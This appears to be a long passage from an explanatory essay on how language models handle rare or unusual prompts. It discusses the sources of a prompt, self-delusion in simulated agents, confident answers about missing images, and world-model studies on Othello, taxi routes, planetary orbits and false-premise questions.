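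Hardly any string has a probability of exactly zero in human writing, because someone might type it. Gibberish could come from a corrupted file or accidental key presses. So a right continuation almost always exists in principle, but for prompts like these it depends on details of p that nobody could specify. The divergence bound allows models with nearly the same loss to differ completely on these prompts too.

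A prompt can also leave the right continuation open by making it likely that the model itself wrote the text, a case Hubinger and colleagues consider. Any continuation is then a good prediction, because the model is predicting its own output and whatever it predicts becomes that output. Accuracy therefore doesn't limit the model's behaviour here, even if the model is otherwise perfect.

### The probable sources of a prompt

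Where the training distribution does settle a continuation, it does so through the sources that could have produced the prompt:

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(source | prompt) · p(continuation | source, prompt)

The sum is over the possible sources, and Bayes' rule gives each source's weight. After reading the prompt, the odds of one source against a second are the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely the prompt is under the first source than under the second.

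Take a prompt that presents itself as a proof published in 2040 by a famous mathematician. Suppose that genuine texts of this kind are 10,000 times rarer in the training distribution than invented ones, such as stories, jokes and forgeries. Suppose also that the details of the prompt, such as its notation and references, are 100 times more likely in a genuine text than in an invented one. Then

odds of genuine to invented = 1/10,000 × 100 = 1/100

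and the chance that the text is genuine is 1/101, or about 1%. A perfect predictor would continue with an invented proof about 99 times in 100, however well it could have continued a genuine one. An invented proof only has to look right.

The figures are made up, but they illustrate how much evidence a user has to supply. The details would have to be 10,000 times as likely to appear in a genuine text as in a forgery to make the odds even, and about a million times as likely to make the text 99% likely to be genuine. Two independent sets of details, each as strong as the one above, would be enough for even odds. But a detail that any competent forger would include doesn't favour either source, and most of what a user can easily type is like this.

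Hubinger and colleagues think that users can solve much of this problem by conditioning on more observations. For a textbook that might be an April Fools' joke, they suggest adding that it was still online on other days, that experts had published detailed analyses of it, and that researchers had endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. They also suggest training models on documents marked with their dates and web addresses, so that users could set these fields directly. They grant that such a mark is just one more observation that somebody could have faked. If developers kept every mark in the training data genuine, a model would have less reason to suspect that a mark was fake.

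Details in a prompt cannot lead a model to treat the text as written in 2040 if the model starts by giving that date zero probability. This could happen if the model has learned that all its data were collected before a certain date. It would then have to attribute every detail of the prompt to someone writing earlier. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure which limits a model would learn, but they think developers could probably train one to predict later texts, for example by showing it the data in order of date.

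An unusual text usually has more than two possible sources. The same record of an exceptionally strong chess game would most likely have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. So a user who hopes to simulate a brilliant person by asking for work far better than people usually produce may get a prediction of what an AI system would produce. A very strange text may also most likely be a prompt that somebody wrote for a language model, since the training data probably contain such prompts. The best continuation could then be a few more lines of the prompt.

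### Observing an action and choosing one

Besides inferring the wrong source, a model may infer causes when the user doesn't want it to infer any. Hubinger and colleagues note that if we learn someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should infer that it was already there yesterday. But if we bury some treasure ourselves so that someone finds it tomorrow, its discovery is no evidence of what was in the ground before. An intervention like this sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. The user who wanted to know about Hubinger's research in another city was also asking about an intervention, one that moves him there without an earthquake.

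*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when a model treats an intervention as an observation. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

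In every record, the opened box contains the prize. Given that the expert opened box 1, a perfect predictor therefore correctly assigns the prize a probability of 1. Now suppose the model chooses a box itself by imitating the expert. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. Its choice becomes part of its input, and it again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

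The mistake is in how the model uses its own choice as evidence. For the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. When the model picks a box at random, these two chances are equal and cancel out, so the choice says nothing about the prize:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

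The "do" is standard notation for an intervention. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

More evidence does not always correct it. They also simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitating model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide by three the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others. But if the model counts its own pull as one of the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six. The pull and the loss together double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in lever 3 after losing on it. In runs of twenty pulls, two of the three simulated models that made this mistake settled on a wrong lever. All three that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the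 best lever by the end.

A language model is in a similar position when it generates text, because each token it samples becomes part of its input. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine asking a model who wrote a research paper. The model cannot identify the author, so it guesses "Maxwell". People who named an author in the training text usually had some reason to, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues accordingly. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the rest of the text already reveals what the writer knew.

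Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem with simulating a capable agent. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time by chance, whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win one game in eight by playing three diamonds and one in four by starting with a heart, so two thirds of the winning games begin with a heart. If we ask a model trained on these games what a winner plays first, it will correctly favour the heart, although a player who can count on choosing diamonds in the later rounds should start with a diamond.

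More data of the same kind cannot fix either problem, because the model already predicts its data correctly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the self-delusion and, in the limit, leads to the best strategy. They also found improvements in simple games. They note that post-training often includes such retraining, so assistants may have these problems to a lesser degree than base models, although the results on simple games do not show how much less.

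Asking for an intervention may not work, because records of what happened do not show what caused what. Suppose that opening a box made the prize appear in it. The expert's records would look exactly the same, but a box opened at random would always hold the prize. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general result that, without causal assumptions, the distribution of the observed variables does not determine what an intervention would do. Human writing contains a great deal about causes, so a model may have learned the necessary assumptions from it, but a prompt may not make the model apply them.

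Some researchers assume that a model's answers to such a prompt roughly match the results of an intervention. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) treats the instruction to assume mastery of a mathematical concept as an intervention that gives the model's simulated student that mastery. The answers may differ from those under an ideal intervention, and the paper's central assumption is a bound on that difference, which includes error from the model's incomplete knowledge. The boxes example is a reason for caution about such a bound, because the model there predicts its records perfectly and is still wrong about the intervention.

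A change to a prompt's meaning also changes its wording. If we replace "male" with "female" in a patient's description, the model's output may change because of the patient's gender or because of the particular words. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls this a compound treatment and proposes comparing its effect with the effect of harmless rewording. The same problem arises when a prompt describes a survey respondent.

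### Imaginary films and a missing blog post

An example from early discussions of the simulator account shows how hard it can be to say which question a model has answered. In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023), a user asks ChatGPT for reviews of films that do not exist, written by fictional characters known for their honesty. The characters review the films, although on the simulator account one might expect an honest character to reply that they have never heard of them. The post explains that people online rarely answer questions about films they haven't seen, and rarely ask about films that don't exist, so a review is a good prediction of the text that comes next.

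Readers offered other explanations. One replied that the model was simulating a skewed sample of people, those who do have an answer. This seems to be the post's own explanation in different words, since the skew comes from who writes online. Another suggested that the model simulates the character in a world where the film exists. That reader pointed out that Spock doesn't exist either, so it isn't obvious that a world with Spock but without the film is the right one to simulate. A third took a request for a review in Spock's style to imply that he had watched the film. If so, the model answered the question correctly, though not as the critic expected.

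The other example comes from Barnes. Her prompt introduces a blog post about language models, gives its title, "The Future Of NLP" (natural language processing), and then lists questions about it. There is no post, but the model still answers that it mentions the field's rapid progress and several applications. Barnes thinks this happens partly because the training data contain documents with missing text, which might have been in an image or been stripped out in processing. The answers in such a document really do refer to a text that the reader cannot see.

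One commenter considered where such a prompt would come from. The user means it to be a complete prompt with questions about an empty post, but the commenter argued that people rarely write that. It is more likely that the post was left out, or that the questions can be answered from general knowledge. Another reader said they would also have made up an answer, unless the prompt had included a statement that the text of the post was complete. Barnes expected this sort of error to be much easier to fix than some others, because a model does something quite different when it copies a quotation from its input than when it invents one. She would have been surprised if nobody could detect the difference.

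Newer models still make a similar error with images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without including the images. The models described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt over 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluations often use, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked 200 times to make a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini-3-Pro named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result.

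A skewed source would explain the diseases, since textbooks and exams presumably contain more pictures of diseased lungs than of healthy ones. It would also fit Asadi and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1 answered more questions correctly when nobody mentioned that the image was missing than when the experimenters told it so and asked it to guess. Exam questions usually come with correct answers, and people who admit to guessing are often wrong. But the researchers think that the request to guess may make the model more cautious, which would also explain the drop. Post-training may have taught these models to answer any question about an image, so the result is only indirect evidence about prediction.

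What a test counts as an error also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) makes up terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, removes any that occur in a very large collection of web text, and checks whether models decline to answer questions about them. Users want an assistant to decline, but for a base model a confident answer may be the better prediction, so a poor result on such a test would not show that the model predicts text badly.

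### Three kinds of failure

When the output on an unusual prompt is not what the user wanted, one of three things may have gone wrong:

- **Wrong prediction.** A right continuation exists and the model misses it, as when it gives the wrong prime factors of a large number.
- **Unintended source.** The model predicts well, but for a different origin of the prompt than the user had in mind. The invented proof from 2040 is an example, and so is the self-delusion, in which the model treats its own choice as the expert's.
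- **No settled answer.** Nothing in the training distribution fixes which continuation is right, as with "abaa".

A single output is rarely enough to tell whether a model has made an error or correctly predicted an unusual document. For example, if a prompt asks for a summary of a blog post but leaves out the post, the model may make up a summary because it failed to detect the omission, or because it correctly predicted how a document with that gap would continue.

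To detect a wrong prediction, we need real continuations of similar prompts that the model has not seen. If the model assigns these continuations clearly less probability than a better predictor does, it is predicting wrongly, and training on more such texts should usually help. We cannot run this test on the asteroid broadcast because nobody has real examples.

To test whether the prompt suggested an unintended source, we can change the evidence about where the text came from without changing its subject. In the blog post example, we could state that the prompt contains the entire post. If the model then answers that the post is empty, it can evidently recognize an empty post, and the original wording suggested a different kind of document. If it still describes the post, a wrong prediction becomes a more likely explanation, though the model may have given the statement little weight. We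 should also test rewordings that leave this evidence unchanged, in case any change of wording has the same effect.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a model treats a named thing as real. The experimenters ask whether the thing is real, begin the answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. For things that exist, their models gave "real" an average share of about 95%. If a model gives "real" a low share for an imaginary film but still writes Spock's review of it, the kind of text it was continuing probably explains the review better than an error about the film does. A high share would point to such an error, although the question is also a prompt and may itself suggest a particular source for the text.

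If a prompt has no settled right continuation, models that fit the training distribution equally well can disagree on it, and more data from that distribution won't necessarily make them agree. One could test for this by training several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared such copies on ordinary text, using small models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For rare words, the copies' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the beginning, even though every copy had become better at predicting the text. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest did not.

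The text in that experiment was real, so its next words had true probabilities, and copies that disagreed about them could not all be right. Disagreement can therefore come from wrong predictions as well as from the lack of a settled answer. It suggests that the answer is unsettled only if it persists while the copies converge on the truth wherever the truth can be checked. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is settled, because copies with the same architecture may share a tendency. Even if every copy continued "abaa" with two b's, the language would not make that continuation right.

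The asteroid broadcast could fail in all three ways. More evidence about the source might rule out the screenplays and hoaxes. Copies of the model might still make different predictions about what a government would tell people in the last hour, and some might also get the physics of the impact wrong. We could check the physics against other sources, but the training data has no record of what a government said before the end of the world.

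## Experiments in which the true distribution is known

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so it is hard to prove that a model has continued a rare prompt wrongly. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining a small world, such as a board game or a street map, and training a model only on sequences generated from it. They can then work out the correct continuations for any prompt that this world allows, however rare, and compare them with the model's predictions. A bad output is also easier to interpret, because these worlds contain no parodies or hoaxes that the model might have been predicting instead.

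### Rare sentences in an artificial language

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, did this with something close to ordinary text. They trained a GPT-2 model (an OpenAI design from 2019) on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and then declared this model to be the language. Its sentences look roughly like English, and anyone who has the model can compute the exact probability p(x) of each one. They sampled a million sentences from it and trained new models on them. Finally, they compared the probability q(x) that the new models gave to 500,000 further sentences with the true value:

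error(x) = log q(x) − log p(x)

The error was negative for most sentences, meaning that the models gave them too little probability. Some of this was inevitable, because the average error over sentences drawn from p is the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is below zero for every imperfect model. Rarer sentences had larger errors, which is a more informative result. Length may account for part of this, since rare sentences tend to be long and errors add up over a sentence. When the experimenters trained on 30 million sentences, the errors shrank at first but levelled off before they disappeared.

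To find out which sequences had received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times each. The model gave the badly damaged sentences too much probability. Greenblatt's hand-built model similarly assigned a little probability to a token that never occurs, but in this experiment the error came from ordinary training.

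The experiment measured the probabilities of whole sentences, so it doesn't show how a model continues a broken one. The models were also small by today's standards, and they were learning a language produced by another GPT-2, which LeBrun and colleagues expected to be easier to learn than real English. The small models that Fehlauer and colleagues compared in 2025 also did poorly on rare words.

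### A board inside the model

The best evidence that a model can learn a rule that holds outside its training data comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the board or the rules. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

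The model could not have achieved this result by memorising games. Othello has four possible first moves, and the experimenters trained another model only on games that began with three of them, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. However, the training games included some of the same boards as the excluded games, because different openings can lead to the same board.

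Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) encode the state of the board. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict what is on each square from those activations. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe applied to an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then let the network finish its computation and checked whether its most probable moves were the legal moves on the edited board. In 1,000 of these tests, no legal game can reach the edited board. The model averaged 0.06 errors per board in these tests, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Without the edit, it would have averaged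 2.59 errors on the same boards. Results for 1,000 reachable boards were similar, with 0.12 errors after the edit and 2.68 without it.

Later studies strengthened this evidence. *Emergent World Representations* needed a fairly complicated probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network uses a simple code. It records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Adding a vector to the activations is enough to change this record. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a similar code even in a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout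 of the board.

The network succeeded on unreachable boards, which are far outside the training distribution, but the experimenters put those boards into the network directly. Someone who uses a language model can only change the prompt, and the model then has to work out the situation from the prompt and what follows from that situation. The edits show that the second step can generalise very well. They skip the first step, so they do not show that a model arrives at the right board after an unusual series of moves. Othello also has a short and complete set of rules, and there may be no such rules for what a government would say before an asteroid strike.

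### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both steps together in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi routes. They started from records of where real taxi rides in Manhattan began and ended, and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They made three sets of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes under simulated traffic, and random walks through the streets. For each set, they trained transformers and analysed the one with the best predictions, which had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

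All three models did very well by the usual standards. They produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origin and destination, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases.

A model can make legal moves while representing little of the game's state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions can also allow exactly the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal many turns later.

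The main test therefore compares longer continuations. If two routes with the same destination have reached the same intersection, any series of turns that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, using only turns that the model gives a probability above 1%. It then checks that each of these turns also gets more than 1% after the second route. If any turn in any continuation does not, the pair of routes fails. On average, the model trained on random walks passed 50% of the time, the one trained on shortest routes 10%, and the one trained with simulated traffic 5%. If the test covers only the next turn, the random-walk model passes every time.

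Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the models' routes. Their procedure places the intersections where they really are and uses real streets wherever it can, adding a false street only when a route makes an illegal turn. For the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or would need flyovers above other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

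Finally, they forced the taxi to take detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Routes in the training data | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
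| Shortest routes in simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the experimenters always forced the legal turn that the model had rated least probable, the random-walk model's result at 75% fell to 51%.

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of such routes would contain no detour, and the model completed 69% of them. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make the model fail.

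This may not count as a wrong prediction. A detour takes the taxi off the shortest route, so data made up only of shortest routes would never contain the resulting sequence. The training distribution therefore doesn't determine how the sequence continues, just as Reizinger and colleagues' artificial language doesn't determine what follows "abaa". It is reasonable to want the model to keep to real streets, but that standard comes from the map, not the training distribution. For the random-walk model, the standard does come from the training distribution, because a random walk could include any of these detours. Its illegal turns are wrong predictions, and they remained rare until the detours became extreme.

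The random-walk model also had by far the most data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the model trained on shortest routes. But the variety of the routes seems to matter more, and the amount of data probably isn't the main reason for its success. The model trained on simulated traffic had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and handled detours no better.

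Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. They tested the model trained on random games and one that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games. The random-game model passed the test of equal continuations on 98% of boards, and at least 96% of its games were legal under every rate of detours. The championship model passed on practically none, and with a 10% chance of a random detour only 5% of its games were legal. Yet a probe had read the board from the championship model with an error rate of only about 9%, so a model can represent the board fairly accurately and still make illegal moves when play becomes unusual. The comparison does not show whether the variety or the amount of training data caused the difference, because there were about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones.

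Human writing is more like the championship games than the random ones, because people write for a purpose and most of the situations they could describe never appear in print. The excellent results on random data may therefore make us too optimistic about language models, although their training text is far larger and more varied than a collection of Othello games.

### How the taxi model loses its place

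Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the random-walk model's activations and found a separate direction for nearly every intersection. By changing the activations, they could "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination, and the model's next turn then went to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

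The network also represents the streets. When the experimenters activated the signal for an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of the streets, and its growth was among the five largest for 93%. So the internal map is good, though this test did not recover all of it. A separate signal gives the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi keeps to real streets but often fails to reach distant destinations.

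According to Beckmann and colleagues, the illegal turns happen because the model loses track of where the taxi is. The network represents several thousand intersections in a small part of its activations, so their signals overlap. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to prevent illegal turns, but it becomes much weaker when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. The signal for another intersection can then exceed it, and the model outputs a turn that would be legal there. Removing the competing signals lowered the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

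Such long and distant positions make up 0.1% of positions in the training distribution but 5.4% of positions in the routes used to draw the map. The bound on divergence allows any error on such a small share of the data. The actual model did far better than the bound requires, leaving the streets on only 8.5% of the test rides.

Overlapping signals also explain why the model passes the simple test of whether its next turn is legal. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals, so when the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. It can then often recover the right position from its record of earlier positions.

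A model can fail the test of equal continuations even when it has correctly tracked two routes to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes. The errors came later, as the continuation grew longer and took the taxi farther away. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the pass rate fell from 98% to 17%.

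The newer study is more convincing about what the network contains, because it changes the activations and observes the effects, while the older one infers a map from the output. But a correct map inside the network does not make the output more accurate. The new explanation is useful for predicting which prompts will cause errors, and so when not to rely on the model. However, it covers only the random-walk model, and the two models that failed after a single detour may have a different problem.

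It also weakens the argument that a model would need an extra mechanism to be right in common cases and badly wrong in rare ones. The taxi model has no such mechanism. It makes mistakes because it saves capacity by storing many places in the same small space, which barely reduces its accuracy on the routes it was trained to predict.

A different training method can reduce the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models trained on the same random walks with different objectives. One model learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map drawn from its routes was closer to the real one than the map from an ordinary transformer, and the model did best on detours between unfamiliar pairs of origin and destination. This supports Greenblatt's view that conclusions about unusual prompts must account for the training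 method.

We can infer little about large language models from the error rates themselves. The random-walk data contain about a million tokens for every intersection in Manhattan, while many facts appear only a few times in human writing. But human writing also includes maps, street directories and explanations of how to read them, while the taxi model was trained only on lists of turns.

### Planetary orbits

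The taxi model had learned the streets that generated its data, but a model can also predict well by using a different rule from the one behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), and it could generate long orbits accurately.

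The simulated planets obey Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

If the model predicted orbits by working out forces, a little further training should teach it to report those forces. The experimenters fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's. The program did return Newton's formula on all five samples when it was run on the predictions of a much simpler method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

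The fine-tuning data included two true values of the force from every test system, and within one system only the distance changes. The model therefore didn't have to determine the force from the planet's positions alone, which no model could do because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The experimenters also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was again wrong.

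Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets, each of which gives a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A model that relies on these quantities should make similar predictions for two systems in nearly the same state. The model often did not, and it made similar predictions for systems in very different states. In the Othello version of this test, models tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. This fits the way the taxi model stores intersections, and it makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next token.

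The experimenters changed the task but not the kind of orbit, so these results don't show that the model predicts unusual orbits badly. A planet pulled only by its star moves in an ellipse, as Kepler discovered before Newton explained why. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that transformers can continue an ellipse without computing any forces.

Liu and colleagues blame part of the original result on how the positions were turned into tokens. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned their order only roughly. In a simplified simulation, they gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

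What these models learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. A model given 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). A model given only two encoded the forces better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions close together in time are enough for Newton's method, since they give the planet's location and velocity.

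The model that fitted ellipses relied less on the law behind the data, but it had the lower prediction error because noise affected it less. The two rules agree as long as a planet orbits a single star. If a second star passed nearby, the planet would leave its ellipse and only the rule based on forces could still be right. Janus had worried about this sort of case. Liu and colleagues speculate that the rule based on forces would work better on unfamiliar orbits, but they did not test this.

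### Large models in small worlds

Unlike these networks, large language models were trained on text that includes Newton's law and the rules of Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave three assistants from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor, but the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not say that the values were forces. The models may have learned the law but not detected that it applied.

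The 2024 study includes a larger test of this kind, with logic puzzles about three people in three seats. Two different sets of clues can leave the same seating plans possible, in which case any further statement is compatible with both sets or with neither. Vafa and colleagues gave a model two such sets and asked whether further statements could be true. GPT-4 had solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating plan, but it gave consistent answers for only 21% of the pairs. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, was consistent on 53%.

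The models tested were assistants that wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the result concerns the consistency of their answers, not the probabilities of a base model. They are also more than two years old, and newer models may do much better on puzzles this small. Even a perfect score would not settle the asteroid broadcast case, because the puzzle has only six possible seating plans, and anyone can list them and check the answer.

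## Tests of language models given false premises or earlier dates

Experimenters tell a large language model to assume something false, such as that the year is 2018, and ask a question whose answer follows from the assumption. The experimenters know what the answer should be, even though nobody can write down the complete rules behind human writing and text with that premise may be rare in the training data. Most of the models tested are assistants, so a poor result can come from how a model handles instructions or from a limit on what it can predict.

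### Altered rules

In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 27, which is 72 in base 10, becomes 73 because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition only has to change when it carries, but one that relies on sums from its training text will tend to answer 72.

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared how language models did on ordinary tasks and on versions that changed a background assumption but kept the task the same. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven tasks. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not they first reasoned step by step. They still usually did better than chance, so they had some general ability.

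A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question about the rule itself. (For base 9, one could ask which number comes after 8; the answer is 10.) GPT-4 usually passed the check but still did worse on the task, so its errors look more like wrong predictions than misunderstandings of the rule. However, a model can state a rule correctly and then stop following it partway through a calculation, which the check wouldn't detect.

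These models are now outdated. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so it is unknown how far such models have closed the original gap. Two later results suggest that the gap remains in some models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports on two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When the rules in the questions contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The paper concludes from the models' written reasoning that they were reciting what they remembered instead of applying the new rule.

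*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open-ended "what if" questions that required following a false premise through a long chain of consequences. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second on both of the main measures, but all six models were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms often govern what follows. Outside those fields, a low score doesn't always mean a wrong prediction, because the question may have no settled answer. For example, several quite different accounts of how Europe would have developed without the printing press may be defensible.

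*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. It splits a question into T, which is 0 if the premise is true and 1 if it is false, and Z, which is everything else. On this account, training data contain answers Y only for true premises, so a model can learn P(Y | T = 0, Z) but not P(Y | T = 1, Z). Every false premise would then fall outside the training data, as detours did for the taxi model trained on shortest routes. Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because human writing contains many answers to hypothetical questions, and textbooks explain how to add in other bases. It is more plausible that the data contain fewer relevant examples for false premises than for true ones, and that the number varies a lot from one premise to another.

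A habit from training can also persist in a new situation when no instruction is involved. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer trained on chess that played Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The model opened with the pawn moves d4 or c4 in about three quarters of its games, while Stockfish, a very strong chess program, did so in 28%. Both moves are legal and may be good in many of these positions, so the preference shows a habit but not necessarily an error.

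### Questions asked as of an earlier date

Suppose a user tells a model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asks what year Tokyo will host the Summer Olympics. The model should say 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 689 questions like this, where a later event that the question doesn't mention changed the answer. They also wrote 675 direct factual questions, such as who is president of the United States, and 303 questions about words whose meaning has changed, such as "TikTok", which once meant only the ticking of a clock.

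One study gave three assistants an earlier cutoff date and checked whether their answers changed to fit it. On average, they did for about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the words, but for only 19.2% of the questions about indirect effects. The study then tested two reasoning models. The table gives the success rates for one of the two wordings of the instruction.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Indirect effects |
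|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 90% | 57% | 48% |

The last column is the clearest sign that reasoning models are better at working out the consequences of a false premise, though o3 still failed about half of the questions on indirect effects. Reasoning models had no advantage on questions about facts, where a model only has to identify that the question concerns something after the given date.

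A base model that answered 2021 might not be predicting badly. An instruction to imitate an AI with a 2018 knowledge cutoff is strong evidence that somebody wrote the text after 2018, so later knowledge may well appear in the rest of the text, even if unintended. The instruction is clearer for an assistant, but the assistant may still treat the question as asking for the true year.

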